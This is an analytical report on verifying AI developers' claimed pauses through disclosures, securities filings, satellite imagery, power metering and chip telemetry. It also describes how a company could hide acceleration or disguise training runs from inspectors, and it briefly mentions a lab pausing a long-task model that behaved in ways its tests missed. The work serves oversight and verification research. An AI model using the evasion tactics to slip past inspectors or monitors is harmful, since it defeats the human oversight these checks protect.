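A long delay can mean only a small lead in ability. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted a chart from METR's study of Anthropic and found that two internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, had the same dates as public ones. The scores in each pair differed by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the 29 points a year by which Anthropic's models had been improving. dprkay took the models in each pair to be versions of the same pretrained model. The November model's lead appears to be larger, and a company's lead can grow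 quickly if it stops releasing models but continues its research.

Internal use can also stop without outsiders noticing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, first disclosed a pause that had already ended. OpenAI had let some staff use a model built for long tasks, but the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had failed to predict. The company paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

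### What happened to the chips

On 6 September OpenAI published unusually detailed measurements of its own research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after the company restricted Astra on 7 August. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction.

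These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2 per cent. An outsider measuring only the total would have seen almost no change, even though Astra-class models had lost more than half their computing power. The restriction clearly affected Astra, but how much it slowed OpenAI as a whole depends on what the other models were doing with the extra chips. Some of that work may have been far less useful than the work it replaced.

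The rise in agent use also suggests that the pauses did not amount to a general slowdown. The Next Web dates the shutdown of a service used for training to 20 July, and the two-week RL pause seems to have begun at about that time. Spending on agents rose sharply in late July. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more per person than in any month since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. OpenAI may still have lost time on its most important projects, as it said, but research activity overall did not stop.

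### How far AI speeds up research

AI's share of the work at OpenAI has grown quickly by several measures. In a post on how agents are changing its work, OpenAI wrote that median agent use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. That means use doubled about every five weeks on average, though from a low base, as staff were switching from chatbots to agents. By mid-August the research organisation was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every workday of human labor", OpenAI said, as quoted by Fortune (2026). Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than total human working time.

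None of this means that research was four times as fast. A workday of agent time is eight hours of running, whether or not the result is any good. OpenAI noted that agents did very little high-level planning. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The spending figures have a similar weakness, because OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. A switch to a more expensive model raises the figure even if the agents do no more work.

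The work that agents don't speed up also limits the overall gain. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding ten times as fast, a project that took 100 days now takes 55, so research speeds up by a factor of only 1.8. If experiments have to wait for chips, the gain is smaller still.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published on 18 November, covered a wider range of measures: the cost of agents relative to human labour, how researchers divide their time, what they think of the tools, how much code they change, how many experiments they run, and an ECI series for OpenAI. The ECI series is the closest of these to a measure of results, because a company can change more code and run more experiments without making better models.

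Rising ability doesn't prove that AI is speeding up the research either. In late 2026 a writer on LessWrong argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents, which were still poor. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the writer suggested that this could be the same gain from large-scale RL, a year later. dprkay preferred a mixed explanation, with one jump from a larger type of model and then a moderate acceleration from using it internally.

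Anthropic let METR look at much more evidence than the public has. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Researchers at both organizations remained quite uncertain about what the evidence meant, so full access would not have settled the question for the public.

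Pachocki was more confident, writing in September that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly drive their own development. He said OpenAI was directing its research towards that goal because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. In the same essay he promised that OpenAI would withhold further scaling as needed. An outsider who heard only that promise would not have known that OpenAI was also trying to automate the research it might need to slow.

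### Disclosures that would reveal an acceleration

OpenAI's Critical threshold for research automation gives a point of comparison for these figures. The threshold is roughly one improvement the size of that from o1 to o3 every four weeks, compared with the twenty weeks it took in 2024. On Anthropic's internal scale, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149, a difference of 6.5 points. A gain of that size every twenty weeks comes to about 17 points a year, and one every four weeks comes to about 85.

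On a rough calculation that assumes the two scales match, Anthropic's recent trend of 29 points a year is about one step every twelve weeks. That is well above the 2024 pace but only about a third of the rate in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Over four weeks, the difference between Anthropic's trend and the Critical pace would be about four points, little more than the uncertainty in a single score. Over three months it would be about 14 points, which would be easy to detect.

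Outsiders could make this comparison only if the company included its unreleased models. The table lists the disclosures that would help most at this threshold and, for each, how a company could still hide an acceleration from someone who relied on it alone.

| Disclosure | Sign of acceleration | How it could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly score of the best internal model | The score rises several times faster than in 2024, or pulls away from the best public model | The company leaves out a model or uses tests that are too easy |
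| Loss of every pretrained model, with the date training ended | Loss falls faster than before | The gains come from RL |
| Computing power used for each training run | The company reaches the same score with much less computation | The company moves costs into smaller runs that it doesn't report |
| Share of chips running agents for staff | The share rises during an announced pause | A more efficient model does more work on the same chips |
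| Date on which staff first used each model | The gap between internal use and release grows | The company counts early use as testing |

Kaplan asked for some of the same information. He proposed tracking loss, how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki wanted regulators to require companies to publish their progress towards self-improvement. If both companies mean this, they may find it easier to agree on what to measure than on what to reveal.

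Each month, a company could publish only the difference between the scores of its best internal model and its best public model, under rules agreed in advance. Rivals would learn how far ahead the internal model was, but not how the company built it. If the difference kept growing during a pause, outsiders would know that the company's research was still advancing, even if it had stopped other work.

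## Capital spending, chip purchases and securities filings

AI companies can choose whether to disclose their internal progress, but they all have to pay for chips. A company whose shares trade on a US exchange must also report its finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, and investors can sue over false statements. This makes financial records harder to fake than a blog post. But they mostly show how much computing power a company has bought, often years in advance, and little about how the company is using it now.

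### From contract to running chip

A developer usually first signs a contract with a cloud company such as Google or Amazon. The cloud company then orders chips, builds or leases a data centre, and hands over the capacity in stages. The delays in the table are approximate, and the steps overlap, because cloud companies order chips while the data centre is still under construction.

| Step | Usual delay | What outsiders can see |
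|---|---|---|
| Computing contract | Months to several years until the capacity is ready | Press releases and securities filings |
| Chip order | About six months to a year until delivery | Chipmakers' total sales, but rarely who bought what |
| Data-centre construction | About one to three years, or longer where electricity is scarce | Building permits and satellite images |
| Installation and testing | Weeks to a few months | Very little |
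| Research and training | Several months until a model's release | Little until the release |

In 2026 Anthropic signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of chips, which it expects to come online in 2027, according to a summary on daily.dev. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes contracts worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027, and another $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Chips ordered under such contracts arrive whether or not the developer has paused a training run, so even a developer that decided today to slow down permanently would probably keep receiving new chips for a year or more.

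A pause doesn't save much on existing chips either. Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts have take-or-pay terms, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), so the company may have to pay even if it leaves the chips idle. A developer that owns its chips spreads their cost over several years in its accounts, and these charges continue when the chips are off. The main immediate saving is on electricity. If electricity is 5 per cent of computing costs, switching off a fifth of the chips for 11 days cuts the quarter's computing bill by about 0.1 per cent.

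### Anthropic's commitments and its summer pause

Before first selling shares to the public, a US company files a registration statement that describes its business, finances and risks. Anthropic first made its statement public on 26 October 2026. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put the company's purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest runs from 2031 to 2045. About $213.8 billion, or 24 per cent, is under arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions, and the remaining $680 billion or so is presumably harder to cancel.

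Forlini put Anthropic's total commitments in the October version at $542 billion to $567 billion, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put them at roughly $800 billion. The November total, a week later, was more than 50% higher than Forlini's figure, but most of that difference probably comes from what each total includes rather than from new commitments. The commitment to Google's cloud did rise, from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

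The amount due in the coming year, about $191 million a day, gives a rough estimate of what idle chips cost. Leaving a fifth of that capacity idle for 11 days would waste about $420 million. This would be a costly signal if outsiders could see it, but the expense also gives the developer a strong reason to use the chips for something else.

Anthropic's third quarter shows how little a partial pause affects a company's accounts. Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks that summer. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating expenses still rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. The expenses included $5.0 billion for short-term computing contracts, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than comparable multi-year deals. A company that pays extra for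 short-term computing is probably not holding back its work overall, although it may need the capacity for customers; Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent that quarter.

### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI has put off any stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). It therefore has no public prospectus, and outsiders learn about its finances mainly from reports of what it tells investors. Its revenue rose nearly 50 per cent from the second quarter to the third, reaching $10 billion. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion over the same period. Adding revenue and losses gives costs of about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third.

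OpenAI's costs rose by about 25% in the three months that included its September pause and, most likely, its two-week RL pause. These figures combine computing with salaries, marketing and all other costs, so they can't show whether research slowed. They may also be unreliable. According to Landymore, the annualised revenue of about $50 billion that OpenAI reported in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

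Outsiders can learn even less about any one developer from the cloud companies' spending. In June 2026 Bogaart and colleagues reported that capital spending by the largest of these companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which is about 12 per cent growth a quarter. They also reported that demand for inference appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If one developer gave up some capacity, another customer would probably take it, and the cloud company would keep building. A long slowdown by several developers at once could reduce capital spending, but so could a shortage of money or electricity.

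### Research or customers

A developer's spending on computing is more informative if outsiders know how much of it goes to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's October filing included this split. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development. The company estimated that less than a third, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers.

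OpenAI had a similar balance two years earlier. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent about $5 billion on research computing and $2 billion on inference, a split of roughly 70 to 30. For 2025, Epoch AI put research at about $9 billion, based on projections, and separately estimated inference at $4 billion for August to December alone. If research spending was even over the year, it came to about $3.75 billion in those five months, slightly less than inference. Research spending was probably rising, so its actual share was likely somewhat larger.

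These estimates may miss some of the computing that serves customers. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for products it sells. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates that this computing equals, at the high end, roughly 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet.

If a developer stopped a large training run and switched the chips to serving customers, the share of its computing used for research would fall. But that share also falls when customer demand grows faster than research, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2025, a year with no announced pause.

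A stable research share of computing doesn't rule out a pause either, because running research agents on chips freed by the pause also counts as research. Anthropic lists internal use of Claude among the purposes of its computing investments, alongside research, model development and customer demand. At the research automation threshold, a quarterly figure for that internal use would be more revealing than the split between research and customers.

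### How an 11-day pause disappears

The 11 days of OpenAI's September pause made up about 12 per cent of the third quarter. If the pause left a fifth of the company's computing idle, the loss for the quarter was

11 ÷ 92 × 0.2 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 per cent

This is small compared with the growth of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing power therefore grew about fourfold a year, or 41 per cent a quarter. If that pace continued in 2026, the pause would have reduced growth in the third quarter to

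1.41 × 0.976 ≈ 1.38, or 38 per cent

To detect the pause, an outsider would have to know to within three percentage points how fast OpenAI's computing power would have grown without it. At 41 per cent a quarter, computing power grows by 2.4 per cent in about six days, so connecting new chips a week late would have much the same effect as the pause.

The loss would be smaller still if the developer used the chips for other research. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for only a minority of research computing, so a developer usually has plenty of other experiments to run. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, extra work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the reduction in Astra's chips. The same reallocation here would cut the loss from 2.4 per cent to less than 0.4 per cent, or about one day's growth.

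A longer or broader pause would have a clearer effect on chip use. Leaving a fifth of the chips idle for a whole quarter would reduce growth in chip use from 41 to 13 per cent. If a company uses 70 per cent of its computing for research, stopping all research for 11 days would reduce that growth to about 30 per cent. But a company with take-or-pay contracts could report almost the same spending whether or not it paused.

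Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has been growing even faster, rising by about two-thirds from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. It spent $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Forlini gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

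### Financial events that would count for more

Some financial decisions would be better evidence of a slowdown than total spending, although each can also have a commercial explanation.

| Event | Why it might indicate a slowdown | Commercial explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer cancels capacity | It gives up computing that it had planned to use | A cheaper offer, late construction, weak demand or a lack of money |
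| It sublets capacity | Its chips do another company's work | High rents, or chips that don't suit its software |
| It lets short-term rentals lapse | This is a quick way to cut computing | Cheaper long-term capacity has arrived |
| It describes a halt in its risk factors | False statements to investors carry legal risk | Lawyers often list risks that never materialise |
| It files a material-event notice about a halt | The notice is public and dated | It needs to explain a failed training run or a missed forecast |

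A large cancellation would be hard to hide because it could affect the accounts of both the developer and its cloud provider. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are listed companies that report the value of their signed cloud contracts, and the loss of one worth $121.3 billion would be noticeable. A developer's finances also help to explain why it cancelled. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it would struggle to blame a lack of money. OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and could give that reason more plausibly.

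Subletting computing capacity is an ambiguous sign of a slowdown. SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, agreed between May and October 2026 to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. This could mean that SpaceX was slowing its own AI work, but the rent alone is reason enough for the deal.

Anthropic has said it plans to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, comes online. A future drop in those rentals could therefore have a commercial explanation. It would be much better evidence of a slowdown if Anthropic's total capacity, short-term and long-term combined, also stopped growing.

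In the risk factors section of a filing, a company warns investors about what could go wrong. A warning that it "may" have to pause development is weak evidence of a pause, because a cautious lawyer would include it anyway. The evidence would be much stronger if the company reported that it had stopped a particular training run in a particular month.

Outsiders can also learn from changes between versions of a filing. In its November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Rijo identified this language as new, so a reader who compared the two versions could date the addition to within a week. By 17 November, Anthropic had filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), giving outsiders more versions to compare.

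This warning concerns research automation, but it is not evidence that Anthropic planned to stop. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. He also reported that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it. He thought the company was understating both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has reason to do this, since investors may fear that caution will cost them money. If a company admitted in its prospectus that safety concerns had halted important work, the admission would therefore be unusually believable.

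### What a false filing would cost

Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement was materially false or misleading when it took effect, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that help sell the shares (the underwriters) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot use this defence.

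Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. Damages under this part of the law can't exceed the offering price, so $81 billion is the theoretical maximum for those shares. Any realistic award would be far smaller, because the company doesn't have to pay for losses it can show had other causes. Even so, the potential liability is far greater than the $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

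After a company lists its shares, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud covers its blog posts and interviews as well as its filings. Investors who sue under this rule must show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Deliberate fraud can also lead to prison. The rule covers private share sales too, so OpenAI could face a claim if it raised money by telling investors about a pause that never happened.

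In cases against Alphabet and Facebook, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as something that "may" happen when it already has. If Anthropic had already met its research acceleration threshold when its registration took effect on 18 November, investors might have argued that "may imminently meet" misled them.

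None of this requires a listed company to announce every pause. It must file a notice called Form 8-K within four business days of certain events, such as the early termination of a contract on which its business substantially depends. Those events don't include a halt to a training run or the expiry of a rental on its agreed date. A short pause may also be too minor to matter to investors. If executives tell selected investors about a material halt, SEC rules generally require the company to tell the public too. This makes it harder for a listed developer to promise caution publicly while privately assuring investors that it will move at full speed.

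Financial reports also lag behind events. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company is due by the end of March 2027, so a halt in early December 2026 might not show up in published accounts for almost four months.

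## Satellite images, power draw and checks on what chips are running

Physical measurements can reveal a change much sooner than financial reports, because chips draw less electricity almost as soon as they go idle. What observers can learn depends on their access, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods by the access they require. Satellites and other "national technical means" require nobody's permission, on-site inspections require the other side's consent, and a third group requires suitable hardware in the data centre. The paper, like most research in this field, is about treaties between states, but the same measurements could test a company's claim that it has paused.

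| Measurement | Access needed | Who can take it today | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | None | Anyone who pays for the images | Capacity |
| Utility meters | The utility's records | Electricity companies | Total power use at a site |
| Fast power meter at a site's input | Permission to install it | The operator | Whether a large training run is under way |
| Network taps | Equipment between the chips | The operator, with devices that are still largely undeveloped | How chips exchange data, and perhaps the kind of work |
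| Probes and records at the chip | Physical access, or readings the operator cannot alter | The operator, and researchers on test chips | Training or inference, chip by chip |

There is no public record of anyone using one of these methods to check an AI company's pause.

### Buildings and cooling seen from above

Epoch AI publishes its satellite tracking of data centres openly, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds sites through news reports, permits and images. It then looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

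Cooling equipment matters most, because chips turn their electricity into heat and the site has to get rid of it. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and measures their fans. It estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and then calculates

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

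The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs gives an approximate number of chips. At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow listed in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

Epoch AI's cooling model gave estimates between 77 and 118 per cent of reference values from other evidence, although Epoch had used some of that evidence to tune the model. It expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 200 megawatts probably has between 143 and 280 megawatts. On 3 December 2026 its database covered about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

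This is accurate enough to catch a large exaggeration. After Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre had reached one gigawatt, Epoch AI published a satellite image that suggested only 350 megawatts of cooling, as reported in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Musk's figure was almost three times as high, a gap well beyond the usual error.

A pause is much harder to see, because the cooling towers are still there after a training run stops. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started operating. The same technique might show that a whole site had stopped operating, but not that its chips had switched from one job to another.

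Outsiders also often can't tell which developer is using the chips at a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists the site's user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)", and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing under deals that don't reveal which buildings they use.

Satellite images can show that construction has stopped. Epoch AI noted that Microsoft had paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025. A slowdown of a year or more across several developers might eventually leave building sites idle too, but idle sites, like a fall in capital spending, can have other causes.

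### Electricity meters and generators

Utilities know how much electricity each customer uses. About 85 per cent of commercial meters in the United States already record it every 15 minutes or every hour (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). Parshall estimates that an H100 in a working server draws about 1 kilowatt, or 1.6 kilowatts with cooling. Switching off 100,000 of them would therefore cut a site's demand by about 160 megawatts, which the utility would record within the hour.

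When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, other work took up most of the freed chips, and total use fell by only about 2 per cent. At a company that draws one gigawatt, a drop of that size would be 20 megawatts, perhaps spread over several sites. Cool weather could lower demand by as much, because the chips would need less cooling.

The public can't normally see these readings, but utilities have used them to find unusual customers. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings at different points on its network to locate cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Parshall notes that American law protects commercial customers less than households from such searches.

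Parshall aims to find undeclared AI chips. This matters for a pause too, since an inspector who watches only the known sites could miss a run elsewhere. Parshall estimates that a secret run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that computation. At the same rate per chip, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 16,000 H100s and 26 megawatts to finish in three months. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, so a new building that uses that much power should attract attention, but someone would still have to link it to the company that claimed to have paused.

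Grid data will cover less of the industry if data centres generate more of their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would supply data centres directly, enough for 65 per cent of American homes. Readings from a gas supplier's meter could partly replace the utility's. These plants also need air-quality permits, which show what a plant is allowed to burn but not its recent fuel use.

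### The rhythm of a training run

A faster meter can show what kind of work the chips are doing as well as how much. In conventional pretraining, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. This happens about once a second, and power demand drops by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange. Customers' requests arrive irregularly, so serving them doesn't usually produce this pattern.

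*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks the repeating cycle in a training run's power draw as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated five-minute recordings, the detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with false alarms in 1 per cent of the recordings without a main training run. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Existing utility meters can't show these cycles because each 15-minute reading combines about 900 of them into one number.

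Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real data centre, and other regular work can set it off, including some ways of processing prompts in batches. Equipment that smooths power demand to help the grid could also weaken the signal, even if the operator isn't hiding anything.

Partial pauses are also hard to verify from power draw. In August OpenAI held back its largest RL run and continued with smaller ones. Even if those smaller runs had a detectable rhythm, meter readings could show only that some training was going on. Outsiders would need other evidence to tell which run it was or how large it was.

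In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that total power alone puts only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing a machine could have done, because some calculations use much less energy than others. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can also rerun the declared work and measure the power it takes.

### Traffic between chips

Data moving between chips also indicates what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposed devices that would copy this traffic and compare it with the work the operator declared. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

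*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates the feasibility of identifying workloads from the traffic inside a server as medium. It warns that this method might not distinguish training from inference, since both split calculations across several chips. It rates the feasibility of looking for jobs that occupy thousands of chips for many days as low. That might work for a cloud provider with many customers, but a state that controls a whole cluster can choose how its jobs appear. A developer that runs its own data centre is in much the same position.

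Network traffic leaving the data center may be more useful for checking a pause. A model that serves customers has to send its answers out, while the outputs it generates during an RL run can stay inside. A cloud provider could measure the volume of outgoing data without reading any of it. If chips that had supposedly switched from training to serving customers were running at full power but sending almost nothing out, an inspector would have good reason to ask what they were doing.

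### Telling training from inference at the chip

Three experiments in 2026 tested how well measurements of individual chips can tell training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the counters built into Nvidia chips, which record data such as power, temperature and memory use. Reading them takes few resources and doesn't slow the work down. But the operator's software reports the readings, so an inspector who distrusts the operator would need hardware that protects them from tampering.

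The other two experiments avoided this problem by clamping a probe around a chip's power cables. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded an Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They found that training stands out most when the software updates the model, because the chip then spends much of its time moving data and draws less power.

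*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the reverse approach, which needs no examples of forbidden training. An inspector first records the permitted work, and the detector then raises an alarm at anything that looks different from that record.

The table adds the facility-level simulation for comparison. The last column covers operators who deliberately disguised their training.

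| Study | Set-up | Result on ordinary work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters read once a second, nine types of chip, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy overall (training or not) | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Outside probe, one H200, 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings of five seconds | 97% accuracy (training, inference or non-AI) | At least 99% for three of four disguises, 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
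| Kimpson | Outside probe, one H200, 23.4 hours of recordings | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes found, half of them within 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% of training runs found | 87% of runs found within a day for the most effective disguise |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All three chip experiments are far smaller than a real inspection would be. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on a single chip, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips.

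Kimpson's method also depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would soon notice. Other faults in the recording made the detector miss hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

If a developer is not disguising its work, a single flag from the chips' built-in counters is strong evidence of training. Rahman and Tajdari's detector flagged 98.9 per cent of training runs and 3.06 per cent of other work, so a flag was about 32 times as likely during training. But if 100,000 chips were all serving customers, the same error rate would produce about 3,000 false flags. An inspector would therefore look for thousands of connected chips that stay flagged for days.

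### Why a reinforcement learning run looks like customer service

That likelihood ratio assumes that a chip is either training or not. But RL training includes inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found that generating attempts took 49 per cent of the time in each step, or 58 per cent when the model reasoned at greater length. Earlier studies cited in the paper found about 70, 85 and more than 90 per cent. Developers generate the attempts with the same software that serves customers.

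Some developers use separate machines to generate attempts and to update the model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL cluster with a large group of machines for generating and a smaller group for updating. Suppose a company uses 8,000 chips to generate and 2,000 to update. A probe on any of the 8,000 will detect inference whether the company continues the run or stops it and gives those chips to customers. For those chips, the reading has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it provides almost no evidence about whether the run has stopped.

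The inspector would have to look at the other 2,000. If the inspector chose 20 of all 10,000 chips at random, the chance of missing every updating chip would be about 1 per cent (0.8²⁰). A few probes could therefore be enough if the inspector picks the chips and has a complete list of them.

Other developers alternate between both jobs on the same chips, so it matters when a recording is made and how long it lasts. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the generating part of a step at 15 to 20 minutes for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. If generating takes 18 minutes out of every 20, a five-second recording at a random moment has at most about a one in ten chance of catching an update. An hour of continuous recording would cover about three updates.

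It is unclear how well existing detectors would recognise even those updates. The three chip experiments list no RL runs among their ordinary training work. The detector for whole data centres looks for chips that work in step, and its designers excluded training in which chips don't. The Mellum2 cluster ran RL without keeping its chips in step, with some machines generating new attempts while others were still learning from earlier ones.

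An inspector could distinguish an RL run from customer service by comparing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, on the same chip at two moments an hour apart. The weights should differ during an RL run and match during customer service. In the Mellum2 cluster, the generating machines receive new weights after each update, whereas a model that serves customers normally keeps the same weights until the company replaces it.

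*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already proposed a system that could supply the comparison. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove how it had produced those weights, and authorities would track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret. Shavit designed the system to find training runs that break agreed rules, but it would also work for checking a pause. The inspector could compare short digital fingerprints of the snapshots without seeing the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets.

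Such a system would take a lot of work. Baker and colleagues list unsolved technical problems with security features built into chips, and warn that companies may have to replace insecure chips.

Even perfect snapshots would not show whether a developer is using a model to automate its research. A finished model that writes code and runs experiments for the company's staff has fixed weights and performs only inference, as it would for a customer. An inspector would need the company's records of who sent each request to tell the two uses apart.

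### Progress without more computing

A company can also improve its models without using more chips or electricity. Parshall's calculations put the current growth in algorithmic efficiency at a factor of three a year, so the same result takes a third of the computation a year later. At that rate, a company that halved the size of its training runs would match its earlier results in less than eight months (12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 7.6). Parshall assumes that efficiency would still grow by 50 per cent a year under a strict treaty, which would make up for the cut in about 21 months.

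Researchers need chips for the experiments that lead to better methods. A meter can record how much power those experiments use, but not whether any of them succeeded. Power use can also fall because of a better method rather than restraint, as with Anthropic's smaller training runs.

### Honest and deceiving companies

An honest company could give outsiders useful evidence now. It could publish readings from the built-in counters on the chips in a paused run, with the dates and the number of chips. It could also let an inspector attach probes to a random sample of the chips, or release power readings for a building used only for training. The readings need not reveal its code, data or weights.

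A developer could prove a pause most clearly by switching its chips off, because an ordinary electricity meter can confirm that a building is using almost no power. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the most dependable fallback when inspectors can't establish what chips are doing. But a shutdown costs much more than moving the chips to other work, which is what OpenAI did in August.

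Published counters are weak evidence if a company is trying to deceive, because the company controls the software that reports them. Satellite images and utility records are harder to falsify, but they don't show what the chips are computing. Probes and taps can come closer to showing that, but the company has to let someone install them. A refusal is only weak evidence against a claimed pause, since companies also refuse access to protect trade secrets.

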